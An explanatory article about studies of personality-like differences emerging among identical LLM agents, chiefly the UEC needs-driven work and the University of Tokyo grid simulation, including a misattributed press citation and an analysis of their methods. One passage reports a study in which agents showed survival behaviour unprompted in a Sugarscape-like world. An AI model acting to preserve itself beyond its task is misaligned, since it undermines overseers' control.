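# Personality-like patterns in chatbots left to interact: the Japanese studies and the evidence around them

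## The January 2026 report and the two studies behind it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. Since 2023, researchers have placed these models in small simulated societies, where several copies move about, exchange messages and keep notes on past events. In most of these simulations, the researchers write a role for each copy beforehand. A few simulations leave out the roles to test whether copies of one model develop differences on their own, and whether those differences resemble personality.

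In January 2026 this role-free work reached the general press with the Live Science story *AI can develop 'personality' spontaneously with minimal prompting, research shows*. Live Science reported that researchers at Japan's University of Electro-Communications (UEC) had let chatbots interact without preset goals, and that distinct personalities had emerged. The researchers had given the chatbots psychological tests and hypothetical scenarios and related the answers to Maslow's hierarchy, which ranks human needs from food and safety up to self-fulfilment. Masatoshi Fujiyama, the graduate student who led the project, took the results to mean that decisions driven by needs bring out more human-like behaviour than roles assigned in advance.

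A month earlier, a team led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind had published a personality test for chatbots in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and applied it to 18 language models, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*. The test measured the personality that finished models show to anyone who questions them. The Japanese claim was stranger because it concerned personality that nobody had written into the models, and the article also discussed what would happen if such a personality turned out hostile. Researchers disagree about whether "personality" is the right word. Science News' *Are AI chatbot 'personalities' in the eye of the beholder?* links this dispute to a deeper disagreement about what chatbots are for.

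The reference at the end of the Live Science article, however, is to a different study by other researchers at another university.

### The order of events

The University of Tokyo study came first. Ryosuke Takata, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami posted the preprint *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024) in November ("LLM" stands for large language model). The journal *Entropy* received their manuscript on 5 November and published it on 13 December under a shorter title, *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions* (2024). The paper describes ten copies of one model that move around a grid and exchange messages with their neighbours.

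The UEC work became public on 29 May 2025, when Fujiyama gave a twenty-minute talk at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Fujiyama and four UEC co-authors titled it *環境との相互作用によるLLMエージェントの継続的な個性創発*, roughly "Continuous emergence of individuality in LLM agents through interaction with the environment" (Fujiyama, Orihara and colleagues, 2025). The abstract describes a simulation of daily life in which the agents had no task and some of them did not survive.

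A peer-reviewed paper in English followed in August 2025, in the proceedings of an engineering conference of the IEEE, the international association of electrical engineers. UEC's research database lists it as Ohsuga (2025), *Personality Emergence in LLM Agents Reflecting Needs through interaction with the environment*. Akihiko Ohsuga was one of Fujiyama's co-authors in May. The English title repeats most of the Japanese one but adds the word "needs", an idea also central to what Fujiyama told the press.

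The university then issued a press release, the only event in the sequence whose date is uncertain. In January 2026, Live Science dated the publicity to "last month", meaning December 2025. But the web page for the release's image was online by 11 October 2025, so the university had prepared at least part of the material by then. The release probably reached journalists in December, though it may have come out earlier and been picked up late by the press. In either case, it came out after the IEEE paper and about a year after the *Entropy* paper.

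### How the article joined them

The article names Fujiyama of UEC and describes UEC's ideas about needs-driven decisions and Maslow, but it cites a paper from the University of Tokyo. It dates the findings to 13 December 2024, lists *Entropy* as the journal, and ends with a full reference to Takata, Masumori and Ikegami.

The *Entropy* paper itself rules out the connection. Its only listed affiliation is the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences. The contribution statement credits all the work to R.T., A.M. and T.I., and a University of Tokyo department and a national research fund paid for it. Takata and colleagues assessed personality with the Myers-Briggs questionnaire and made no use of Maslow's hierarchy. Their agents could not get hungry or die. Their paper also appeared five and a half months before Fujiyama's talk.

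One can only guess how the wrong reference got into the article, but the two projects are easy to confuse. Both teams were reacting against *Generative Agents*, a 2023 simulation by researchers at Stanford University and Google in which every inhabitant of a small town began with a written biography. Fujiyama and colleagues object that characters fixed from outside produce only a limited range of social behaviour. The Tokyo group likewise wanted to start with the group and let individuals emerge afterwards. Both teams work in Tokyo and write about emergent individuality. The *Entropy* paper is also free to read, while the paper accompanying Fujiyama's talk is password-protected, so someone searching in a hurry for the source of the press release could easily find the wrong one.

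The evidence comes from two smaller pieces of work by separate groups, which the article mistakenly presents as one study with a design based on needs and a publication record going back to 2024. If both hold up, they support the general claim better than a single study would. But only the UEC work supports the idea that needs in particular bring out personality, because the *Entropy* paper did not test needs.

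At least one other outlet repeated the error. Daily News Hungary's *Will AI personality ever be real?* attributes the research to UEC, names Fujiyama as project leader, explains Maslow's five levels, and says the study was published in *Entropy* in December 2024. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, a research paper from November 2026, correctly credits the *Entropy* study to its three authors.

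### From language model to agent

Both studies use language models. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. Given a text, called the prompt, the model computes a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. A program uses these scores to pick one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot is a language model that has been trained further to give helpful answers and placed in a program that presents the exchange as a conversation.

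The choice of the next word usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature fixes how much. If word *i* has score *s*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the program picks that word with probability

p(i) = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*),

where the sum runs over all candidate words. Suppose only two words are in play, "wait" with score 2 and "walk" with score 1. At temperature 1 the program picks "wait" 73% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the figure rises to 88%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero the higher score always wins, and the same prompt gives the same answer each time.

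An agent is a language model run in a loop. At every step, a program assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a description of the agent's situation, any new messages and the agent's memory. The model produces text, and the program turns part of it into an action, such as a move of one square, and stores another part as the memory for the next step. This memory is only a written note. The model itself retains nothing between steps, so anything the note leaves out is lost unless another part of the prompt supplies it again. In many simulations the agent rewrites the note at every step from the previous note and the latest messages, and a stray detail that survives a few rewritings can become a lasting part of it.

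All ten agents in the Tokyo simulation shared a single model, but Takata and colleagues specify that it passed no context from one agent to another. An agent learned about its neighbours only through messages in its prompt.

This kind of simulation involves no training, though the news coverage makes that unclear. Live Science refers to "the training based on Maslow's hierarchy of needs", which could lead a reader to think the researchers had altered the network. Training changes a model's weights and so affects every later answer it gives to anyone, while a prompt affects only the answers that follow it.

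### How identical copies grow apart

If two agents run on the same model and its weights don't change, any difference between them has to come from the text in their prompts or from chance in the choice of words. An invented example shows how little it takes to make them differ. Agents A and B run on one model at temperature 1, stand beside the same river, and can either wait or walk. Neither has a memory yet.

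| Step | A's memory | Chance that A waits | B's memory | Chance that B waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 73% | none | 73% |
| 2 | "I waited by the river." | 88% | "I went to look around." | 27% |
| 3 | "I keep watch here while B explores." | 95% | "I explore while A keeps watch." | 12% |

At the first step, both agents have the same odds of waiting. A happens to wait, B happens to walk, and each writes down what it did, so their prompts differ at the second step. Because a language model continues text in a way that fits what came before, A's note about waiting makes it more likely to wait again, while B's note about walking makes it less likely to wait. A waits again. B keeps walking and sends A a message about it, and both agents' notes now describe a division of labour. By the third step, an observer would call A cautious and B adventurous.

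The model has not changed. The agents differ because of their histories, which exist only as text. If the experimenter swapped the two notes, along with the names in them, B would keep watch and A would explore. Rerunning the simulation from the start might also make A the explorer.

Pólya's urn is a simple model of the same effect from probability theory. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends heavily on the first few draws. Before the first draw, every level from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Urns that start out identical therefore end up with lasting differences.

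Agents are more complicated than urns. Training gives all copies of a model shared tendencies that can make them more alike again after they diverge, and a situation with only one sensible response will hide any differences between them. Messages may make agents sound alike, as they copy one another's phrases, or lead them into complementary roles, as happened with A and B. The urn is still a useful comparison. Chance and a running memory are enough to make copies diverge, so divergence alone is weak evidence that interaction shaped them. To attribute the divergence to interaction, an experimenter needs a comparison group of agents that keep notes but receive no messages.

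### Traits and the tests for them

Psychologists use "trait" for a tendency in how a person thinks, feels and behaves that lasts over time and shows up in different situations. An extravert talks readily at work and at parties, and will probably do so next year. The same person may sit silently through a funeral. Because behaviour also depends on the situation, one observation is weak evidence of a trait. Traits are also comparative. Cognition Today's *AI has a Personality, but it doesn't mean anything… yet* argues that empathy and narcissism are meaningful terms only because people have more or less of them.

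A personality trait is harder to attribute in a language model than in a person, because it could belong to the trained model or to a character the model has been prompted to play. Training leaves each model with its own habits. In the interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, the Claude models come across as reliable and helpful, and the Gemini models as creative and prone to go "all over the place". Bin Han, a doctoral student whose work appears in USC Viterbi's *How AI Got A New And Improved Personality* (2025), has studied whether models can generate the behaviour of virtual characters from prompts. Mizuki Sakai and colleagues steered the personality of agents to see how their cooperation changed. PsyPost's *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* cautions that the results may not carry over to other models, or even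 to other versions of the same one.

The Japanese studies are about the combination of a fixed model and a growing memory. They looked for differences between agents in answers or conduct that last over time. "Personality-like pattern" is a safer name for such a difference than "personality" because it makes no claim about inner experience.

The Tokyo group looked for such patterns with the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers developed from Carl Jung's theory of psychological types. The study used a version with 93 two-choice questions, scored on four scales. Extraversion or introversion (E or I) concerns whether a person turns outward to company or inward to reflection. Sensing or intuition (S or N) concerns whether they attend to concrete facts or to patterns and possibilities. Thinking or feeling (T or F) concerns how they decide,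 and judging or perceiving (J or P) whether they like matters settled or open. One letter from each scale makes a type, such as INFJ, so there are 16 types.

The letters don't show how close a result was. On a scale of 21 questions, someone who gives the extraverted answer 11 times is typed as E, and someone who gives it 10 times is typed as I. A person near the middle can therefore change type by changing one answer, while someone who never gave the extraverted answer could change ten and still be an I. So the number of types in a group can overstate or understate how much its members have changed.

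Most academic research on personality uses the Big Five instead. The scheme came from studies in which psychologists found that the words people use to describe one another cluster along five dimensions. Openness covers curiosity and a taste for new ideas, conscientiousness covers order and self-discipline, and extraversion covers sociability and energy. Agreeableness covers warmth and trust towards others, and neuroticism covers how easily a person becomes anxious or upset. A typical questionnaire asks how strongly a person agrees with short statements, often on a scale from 1 to 5. The person gets a graded score on each dimension and isn't sorted into a type by a cut-off in the middle, so a small change in the answers changes the score only slightly.

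An agent takes either test the same way it does everything else. The experimenter's program puts a question into the prompt, usually with the agent's current memory, and the model continues the text with an answer. Agent A, whose note describes keeping watch by the river, would probably choose the quieter option on many questions, and Agent B the livelier one. Their scores would differ only because of a sentence or two of notes and chance.

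## The University of Electro-Communications study: agents driven by needs

Masatoshi Fujiyama, Ryohei Orihara, Yasuyuki Tahara, Akihiko Ohsuga and Yuichi Sei of UEC put language-model agents into a simulated environment without giving them a task. They wanted to know whether the agents would form varied relationships, and whether individuality would appear and keep changing while the simulation ran. The word "continuous" in the title of their May 2025 talk refers to this change.

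Most of the agents gathered in clusters, but some stayed on their own. Fujiyama and colleagues found that the clustered and isolated agents survived at different rates, though they don't say in their abstract which group survived more often. The two groups also differed in how the direction of their remarks shifted and in how their personalities changed.

According to the university's press release, the agents made decisions based on needs instead of fixed traits, and the researchers both tested individual agents and studied groups through the topics of their conversations. Live Science reports that the researchers next plan to study how shared topics arise and how the personality of a whole population changes over time, and that they see possible uses in training simulations and game characters.

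The public record lacks most of the details needed to judge the work: the language model, the number of agents, the contents of the world, the length and number of runs, the names of the tests and the scores. UEC's database entry for Ohsuga's peer-reviewed paper in English gives only a title and a venue. The size of the reported effects is therefore unclear. For example, the abstract would be consistent with survival rates of 90% and 85%, or of 90% and 20%.

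### Reading the difference between clustered and isolated agents

Being with others may have kept some agents alive, for instance if they shared food or warned one another of danger. But if one part of the environment had more food, agents would gather there and survive because of the food, whether or not they ever spoke. An agent might also have ended up alone because its neighbours had died. Any of these would produce the same difference in survival between the two groups.

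The shift in what the agents said is easier to explain. An agent in a cluster has its neighbours' messages to respond to, while an isolated agent has only its own notes and surroundings to write about. The two will therefore soon write about different things, which alone tells us little about character. *OpenLife* (2026), a project with long-running agents that talk to people and to each other on the chat service Discord, makes this distinction explicitly. Its agents grew less alike over time in what they wrote when nobody had messaged them. The measure compared the content of their writing, so the paper treats the result as a difference in concerns and behaviour, "not a stable personality".

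The change in personality is the most important of the UEC results, but the deaths make it harder to interpret. Suppose an early test of ten isolated agents finds five cautious and five bold. If four of the bold ones then die, the cautious share rises from 50% to 83%, or five of six, even though no agent has changed. An experimenter can avoid this error by comparing early and late results only for agents that took both tests. The Japanese abstract uses a word for transformation, which suggests that the team followed agents over time, but it does not describe how.

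### Maslow's hierarchy

The hierarchy that Live Science mentions dates from 1943, when the American psychologist Abraham Maslow sorted basic human needs into five sets:

- physiological needs, such as food, water and sleep
- safety, which includes protection from danger and a reasonably predictable life
- social needs, meaning affection and a place in a group
- esteem, both from other people and from oneself
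- self-actualization, or becoming what one is capable of becoming

Maslow ranked these needs by strength, though someone else drew the familiar pyramid. When several needs go unmet, the lowest tends to take over, so a person who hasn't eaten for two days thinks about food before reputation. Maslow thought a higher need could matter before the lower ones were completely satisfied, and he later added a level beyond self-actualization.

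The scheme gives a simulation designer a short list of quantities to track and a rough rule for which takes priority, so nobody has to write a timetable for the agent. If hunger rises quickly and loneliness slowly, the agent will eat several times a day and visit a friend now and then.

The computer scientist Peter Norvig told Live Science that AI learns from stories about human interaction, so its training data express the idea of needs well. A model prompted with "she has not eaten since yesterday" can draw on many stories about what a person does next. This makes human-like behaviour weaker evidence of anything new in the agents. Chetan Jaiswal, a professor of computer science at Quinnipiac University, described the resulting personality as "a patterned profile created using training data". An agent that looks for food and then for friends might be repeating the usual order of events in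 human writing.

### How a need can drive an agent

Two other teams have published descriptions of needs-driven agents that are detailed enough to follow step by step. Their designs are separate from UEC's, but they show what "driven by needs" can mean in a working program.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human-Like Daily Activities with Desire-Driven Autonomy*, describe the Desire-driven Autonomous Agent, or D2A, which they first posted online in December 2024. In their main experiment a character called Alice lives in a locked house with four rooms. The program tracks eleven desires on a scale from 0 to 10, where a high number means satisfied. Six are bodily (hunger, thirst, sleepiness, cleanliness, comfort and health), and the others are safety, social connection, joy, passion and spiritual satisfaction. Each desire also has a target value. One step of the simulation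 then goes like this:

1. The program lowers each number by 1 with a set probability, so that satisfaction wears off.
2. The language model turns the numbers into sentences. A 2 for food becomes a description of someone nearly starved who can't concentrate.
3. The model proposes three activities that might help.
4. For each activity, the model imagines how Alice would feel afterwards.
5. The model picks the activity that promises the most satisfaction.
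6. A separate part of the simulator, the Game Master, describes what happens, and the model rescores the desires. In one illustration, a light meal raises the food score from 2 to 8.

Wang and colleagues add up the remaining shortfalls to get a measure of dissatisfaction:

dissatisfaction = Σ max(target − current value, 0),

where the sum runs over all the desires. Suppose Alice has targets of 7 for food, 9 for social connection and 6 for joy, and current values of 2, 8 and 9. Her dissatisfaction is 5 + 1 + 0 = 6. The surplus of joy doesn't make up for hunger. If a meal lifts food to 8, the total falls to 1, and the missing point of social connection becomes her largest shortfall. At the next step a phone call may look better than another meal.

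When Wang and colleagues removed the verbal descriptions from step 2, the agent had trouble interpreting its state and met its desires more slowly. Adding a plan for the next few hours made performance slightly worse, probably because the agent kept to the plan after its desires had changed.

To test whether the behaviour looked human, the team compared D2A with three existing designs, all running on the language model Llama 3.1 70B. ReAct reasons about a goal before each action, BabyAGI works through a ranked list of tasks, and LLMob plans from the habits in a character's profile. Another language model, GPT-4o, read pairs of activity sequences and chose the more human-like one, making 100 comparisons for each pair of designs. If the paper's chart is read the way its text describes, D2A won 85% of the comparisons with ReAct, 72% of those with LLMob and 66% of those with BabyAGI. A check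 against human judges gave some support to GPT-4o's choices. More than three quarters of the people agreed on 11 of the 19 test pairs, and GPT-4o made the same choice as them on all 11.

The evidence on dissatisfaction is weaker. D2A clearly beat the other designs over eight steps from random starting values, but it was the only agent that had access to its desires and so could try to satisfy them. When every desire started at 5, D2A lost most of its lead. Three people who each planned a morning in the same house reduced dissatisfaction more than any of the programs did.

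D2A also provides little evidence about whether personality can emerge by itself, because its designers built traits into the agents' needs. An "extremely sociable" Alice has a target of 9 for social connection, and a "slightly sociable" one has a target of 7. In a second experiment, set at a party in a park, an extremely sociable Alice began with a social connection score of 1 and joined a group discussion. She would have seemed outgoing to anyone watching, but the designers had given her that trait before the party began.

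Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, follow Maslow more closely and treat bodily and social needs differently. On their scale a high number means that the need is pressing. Hunger and fatigue grow by themselves and shrink when the agent does something about them:

N(t) = min{N_max, N(t − 1) + growth(t) − satisfied(t − 1)}.

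Here N(t) is the level of the need at step t, N_max is its maximum, and "satisfied" is the amount of the need that the agent's previous action met. Suppose an agent starts with a hunger of 0.4 on a scale that ends at 1, and hunger grows by 0.2 an hour. After three hours without food, its hunger is 1.0. An hour later it is still 1.0, because the scale stops there. The agent then eats a meal worth 0.7, and the next update gives 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. An agent that never eats does not die under this rule, so a simulation in which agents can die, as they could at UEC, needs a separate rule for death.

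Yan and colleagues make safety and social needs change in response to events instead of growing steadily. When something happens to an agent, the language model takes the event and the agent's profile and memories as input and estimates how much each need has changed. In one sample output, the social need reaches 0.8, with a recent rejection listed as the reason.

A hunger rule that is the same for everyone pushes all the agents towards the same behaviour at roughly the same times, whereas an event rule can push them apart. Two agents may receive the same cold reply, but the one whose notes record three earlier rejections may come away with a much greater need for company than the one whose notes record many friends. A social need can therefore strengthen the feedback between memory and behaviour that makes identical copies diverge, but only once their memories differ.

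A need still leaves open what the agent will do about it. In Yan and colleagues' design, the model lists possible actions and scores each one from 0 to 1 for the agent's attitude to it, for social approval and for feasibility. The program takes a weighted sum of the three. One sample prompt concerns dinner:

| Action | Attitude | Approval | Feasibility | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
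| Cook at home | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Order delivery | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Go to a restaurant | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, the agent cooks. If feasibility had more than 60% of the weight and the other two scores split the rest equally, it would order delivery. Two equally hungry agents could therefore look different, one domestic and one lazy, because they weight the scores differently.

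To see what the needs contributed, Yan and colleagues compared their agents' movements, with and without needs, against a week of travel data from 159 people in Beijing. Removing the needs raised the error in how far the agents ranged from home from 0.023 to 0.371, and the error in the sequence of their intentions from 0.094 to 0.392. Act2Loc, an older kind of movement simulator, did almost as well on distance, with an error of 0.024, but its error on intentions was 0.391. So a program can reproduce how far people travel without modelling needs, but modelling them helped much more with reproducing why the agents went out and in what order.

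Another of their experiments shows how much the planning step affects the agents' behavior. With the same level of social need, agents that planned made 12.3% of their trips to see other people, compared with 23.3% for agents that didn't plan. The real figure was 15.4%.

Both teams measured how closely simulated behaviour resembled human behaviour. Their results make it plausible that needs would give the UEC agents more lifelike daily behaviour. These experiments did not address whether needs also make identical agents develop different characters.

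### Is a need a goal?

Live Science introduced the UEC research by saying that the chatbots had interacted "without any preset goals". In their abstract, Fujiyama and colleagues claim only that they set no task in advance. In one sense, a need to eat is still a goal that the designers built in, because it makes some outcomes better than others from the first step. It differs from a task, such as finishing a report or holding a party on Friday, because it never ends.

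Likewise, if the designers gave the UEC agents a social need like the one Maslow described, they gave them a reason to seek one another out, and the clusters are roughly what one would expect. The isolated agents would then be the more interesting result, because they had the same need but stayed apart.

Wang and colleagues present D2A as an alternative to agents that follow explicit task instructions, yet they describe its primary goal as living comfortably and fulfilling its desires. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) makes a general point about agents that set their own tasks: "there is no absolute open-endedness". Such an agent chooses its immediate goals, but its program and standing instructions limit what these can be, even if the instruction is as vague as maximizing its long-term creative impact. On this view, the UEC agents could choose only what to do about the needs they were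 given.

An agent might still have goals even if every mention of needs were deleted from its prompt. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed agents in a world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for sugar. The paper reports that the agents showed survival behaviour without being explicitly told to survive. This fits Norvig's remark about training data. People in stories usually try to stay alive, so a model continuing a story about a hungry character will probably have that character look for food.

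The UEC team has a reasonable answer, though, because its objection was to roles written in advance. A persona such as "a shy baker who dislikes crowds" specifies how one agent will differ from its neighbours. A need to eat that every agent shares can help explain what the agents have in common, but it can't by itself explain why one joins a group and another stays alone.

This answer works only if all the agents start with the same needs at the same strength. D2A would not meet that condition, since its starting values are random and its targets come from trait words. An agent that starts with a stronger need for company than its neighbours has in effect received a personality trait as a number.

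*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, makes the same distinction as UEC. It contrasts teams in which every agent has an assigned role with open-ended simulations that have no "prior role assignment", where researchers study what social structure grows out of local interactions. An agent in such a simulation can still have aims, so describing the UEC work as "without any preset goals" was too strong. "Without preset roles or tasks" would have been accurate.

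### Separating needs, memory and chance

Fujiyama concludes that needs encourage human-like personality more than roles do. Testing this requires at least two groups of agents, one with needs and one with written roles, in the same world and on the same language model. Even a clear difference between the groups would not show what made agents within the needs group differ from one another, because memory and chance can produce such differences without needs. An experimenter could separate the possible causes by changing one thing at a time.

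| Change to the simulation | Result that would support the suspected cause |
|---|---|
| Keep hunger and death in the world, but leave needs out of the prompt | Agents differ less, so the wording about needs was driving them apart |
| Remove hunger and death from the world as well | Agents differ less still, so pressure from the world mattered too |
| Exchange two agents' notes halfway through | Each takes on the other's behaviour, so memory carried the difference |
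| Restart many times from the same positions | A different agent becomes isolated each time, so chance chose it |
| Cut off messages to randomly chosen agents | They change as the naturally isolated agents did, so isolation caused the change |

The first change is practical, since Wang and colleagues did something similar when they tracked their comparison agents' desires without showing the agents the numbers. A world without hunger or death is equally easy to build, and the agents in the University of Tokyo's *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions* lived in one. But that simulation can't serve as a control for UEC's, because a different team built it for a different purpose. For a fair comparison, one team would have to run both versions in the same world.

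Some evidence suggests that an experiment on needs should hold memory constant. In their last experiment, Yan and colleagues simulated six weeks of pandemic restrictions and compared people in high-income and low-income groups. In the real data, the mobility measure fell by 11.8% for the high-income group and 16.4% for the low-income group. The full agents came fairly close, at 9.8% and 12.9%. When the researchers removed the parts of the program that stored experience and learned from it, the measure fell by about 19% in both groups, even though the agents still had needs. The two groups had started in different circumstances, so this is only indirect evidence about identical copies.

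Chance enters the tests as well as the simulation. A language model that draws its words at random can give different answers to the same questionnaire twice in a row. To find out how much of this is noise, an experimenter can freeze an agent's notes and give it the same test many times. Let *W* be the variance of one agent's scores across these repeats, averaged over all the agents, and let *B* be the variance between the agents' true averages. Then

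*R* = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between agents. With *B* = 3 and *W* = 1, *R* is 75%, and a single test says a good deal about which agent is which. With *B* = 1 and *W* = 3 it is 25%, and most of what looks like individuality in a single round of testing is luck. A high *R* would still leave open whether a questionnaire written for people measures the same thing in a language model.

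The number of runs matters more than the number of agents. Agents in one simulation read each other's messages, so their behaviour isn't independent. If one agent suggests meeting by the river and nine others come along, the experimenter has seen a cluster form only once. Even with a hundred agents, an early accident could determine the whole social structure of a run, and only new runs from the same start would reveal this.

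Sei (2026), a co-author of the UEC study, went on to compare groups of identical language-model agents with groups whose agents differed, in a March conference presentation titled *Evolution of Collective Intelligence*.

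## The University of Tokyo simulation: ten identical agents

Readers can check the University of Tokyo study much more closely than UEC's. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami give the model and its settings, the prompts, and every agent's personality type before and after the main run.

The team placed ten agents at random on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. The grid wraps around, so an agent that walks off the top edge reappears at the bottom. The agents began with no task, character or memories. All ten ran on Llama 2 7B chat, a small open model that Meta released in July 2023 and newer models have since overtaken. The program drew each word fragment from up to 40 of the most likely candidates, at a temperature of 0.7.

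One step of the simulation goes like this:

1. Each agent writes a message, based on its memory and the messages it last received.
2. The program delivers the message to every agent within five cells in any direction, diagonals included. An agent with nobody in range receives the text "No Messages".
3. Each agent rewrites its memory as a summary of the situation, using its old memory and the new messages.
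4. Each agent chooses a move on the basis of its memory, either one cell up, down, left or right, or "stay".
5. All ten agents move at once.

Every prompt also contains the agent's number and coordinates. The prompt for the move includes the agent's memory but not the messages, so a neighbour can influence where an agent goes only by changing what the agent writes in its memory. The main run lasted 100 steps and took about six hours on one graphics processor.

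An agent's five-cell range covers a square of 11 by 11 cells, less than 5% of the grid, so an agent placed at random has a 64% chance of starting with no other agent close enough to hear. Agent 0's first memory, printed in the appendix to the preprint *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, notes a greeting from Agent 1. Agent 0 was at (24, 48) and Agent 1 at (26, 2), only four rows apart because the grid's edges wrap around.

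### Staying and walking

The agents strongly preferred some directions. They mostly moved up or right, stayed put less than half as often as they made either move, and hardly ever went down or left. The team also saw a bias in GPT-4, and some commands were still preferred after the team renamed them as compass points. Because all the agents shared the bias, it couldn't explain differences between them, so the team looked at which agents used the "stay" command.

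Agents 0, 1, 2 and 9 stayed often, while Agents 3 and 7 did not. Agents 5 and 8 began to stay only after they had joined a cluster, meaning a chain of agents each within message range of the next. The team concluded that agents tend to stay once they have been in a cluster, but not before.

Staying put could also cause clustering, since two agents that stay near each other remain a cluster, whereas two that keep walking tend to drift apart. Agents 5 and 8 support the team's reading because they were in clusters before they began staying put. Agent 9 is harder to explain because it kept staying put despite belonging to a cluster only at the first step, though that early meeting may have left a lasting trace in its memory.

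### Messages, memories and an imaginary treasure

To compare what the agents wrote, the team used one program to turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and another to plot the texts on a flat map. The messages gathered around a few topics, and agents in the same cluster wrote similar things. The memories were much more scattered. According to the team, messages become similar because all nearby agents can read them, while memories stay private.

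Part of the scatter probably arises because each memory is a rewritten version of the same agent's previous one. An agent's hundred notes will therefore resemble each other and tend to form their own cluster on the map, whatever they contain. The map is good evidence that the agents kept separate histories, but not necessarily that they developed different characters.

The grid was empty, but the agents soon began describing things in it. AI researchers call such inventions hallucinations. According to the preprint's appendix, a cave system first came up at step 4, a hidden treasure at step 10, trees that seemed to form a map at step 16, and a hill that would make a good lookout at step 19. The cave and the hill spread within one cluster, and the treasure and the trees within another.

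Agent 0's memories show that it acquired a goal from an invented treasure. The designers had given the agents no goal, and after the first step Agent 0 wrote, "I do not have any specific goal or objective at this time". By step 100 it described itself as one of ten agents "forming an alliance to find a hidden treasure", with a voting system, rotating leaders and regular check-ins, and it proposed to lead the investigation of the trees. The treasure had remained in its memory note through about ninety rewritings.

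Hashtags spread in the same way. Agent 0 used "#agent0", "#cooperation" and "#competition" at step 1, and Agent 1 picked them up. The cluster kept using them until step 34, and Agent 8 adopted them when it joined. The team interprets this as the beginning of a social norm. Simple copying would explain it equally well, since each agent received its neighbours' hashtags before writing its next message. An experimenter could test for a norm by adding an agent that uses different hashtags and seeing whether the others try to correct it.

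The team also ran the messages through a program that scores text for six emotions. Joy scores were generally high. In Agents 0 and 1, which shared a cluster, joy scores fell and fear scores rose at the same time on several occasions, but Agents 2, 4 and 6, which shared another cluster, showed no such pattern. Some changes occurred in only one agent, such as a rise in Agent 6's anger score around step 50. The scores measure wording, so agents that copy each other's phrases will get similar scores. Two clusters from one run are too few to show why scores moved together in one cluster and not the other.

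### The personality test

For the Myers-Briggs test, the team reused the movement prompt, replacing the request to move with a test question. An agent's answers could therefore depend on its number, coordinates and memory, but not directly on anything its neighbours had just written. Each agent answered all 93 questions at step 0 and again at step 100.

| Type at step 100 | Agents | Their type at step 0 |
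|---|---|---|
| ISTJ | 1, 2, 4, 5 | INFJ |
| ENTJ | 3, 7, 8 | INFJ |
| ESFJ | 0 | INFJ |
| ESTJ | 6 | INFJ |
| ISFJ | 9 | INTJ |

Nine of the ten agents started as the same personality type, but by the end the group included five types. The team describes the ISTJ type as modest, practical and orderly, and the ENTJ type as outspoken and good at leading. It suggests that the agents may have taken on roles as followers and leaders. Even agents of the same type gave somewhat different answers at step 100, so the team concludes that every agent had acquired different traits.

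Interpreting the agents as leaders and followers fits poorly with what happened on the grid. Two of the three ENTJ agents, the supposed leaders, were Agents 3 and 7, which rarely stayed. The team attributed this to a lack of experience in clusters, which would mean these two agents had no group to lead.

Much of the change was also shared across the group. Nine agents started with an F, for feeling, and eight of them switched to T, for thinking. All ten started with an N, and seven switched to S. One possible reason is that the agents answered with an empty memory at step 0 and a full one at step 100. If the other agents' notes resembled Agent 0's, with its procedures and task lists, they may have pushed most of the group towards practical, logical answers. That would be a real effect of memory on the test, but it wouldn't show individuality, which requires the agents to change in different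 ways. The clearest sign of individual change is on the first scale, where all ten agents started as introverts and five became extraverts.

At step 0, the agents' scores on three of the four scales were near 50%, so a few different answers could change a letter. Scores on the fourth scale, judging versus perceiving, were further from 50%, and all twenty results end in J. This is what one would expect if letters changed mainly where the scores were already close to the boundary.

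In the test at step 0, Agents 0 to 7 gave identical answers to all 93 questions. Agents 8 and 9 answered slightly differently on the thinking-feeling scale, and the difference was enough for Agent 9 to be scored as T rather than F. At that point the agents differed only in their numbers and positions, so a label or a pair of coordinates was enough to give one of the ten a different personality type.

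The team took its testing method from *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?* (Pan and Zeng, 2023), which showed the same sensitivity. Pan and Zeng gave a model called Bloom a description of an outgoing, imaginative character and tested it again. One of its answers on the sensing-intuition scale changed, moving the score from 14–12 to 13–13. The letter changed from S to N because their scoring gives ties to N.

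The Tokyo team also says that its agents' starting type, INFJ, mostly agrees with what Pan and Zeng had found for Llama 2. But the model Pan and Zeng typed as INFJ was OpenLLaMA 7B v2, which was built by another group, not Meta, so the two results are not measurements of the same model. OpenLLaMA gave 10 extraverted answers and 11 introverted ones, so switching one introverted answer would have made it an ENFJ.

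### Changing the hearing range

A single run can't separate the effect of messages from the effects of memory and chance, so the team ran the simulation ten times at each of six hearing ranges. The third column of the table below gives the average number of other agents that each agent would hear if all ten stood at random positions.

| Range in cells | Share of the grid within range | Others heard on average |
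|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6 |
| 15 | 38% | 3.5 |
| 20 | 67% | 6.1 |
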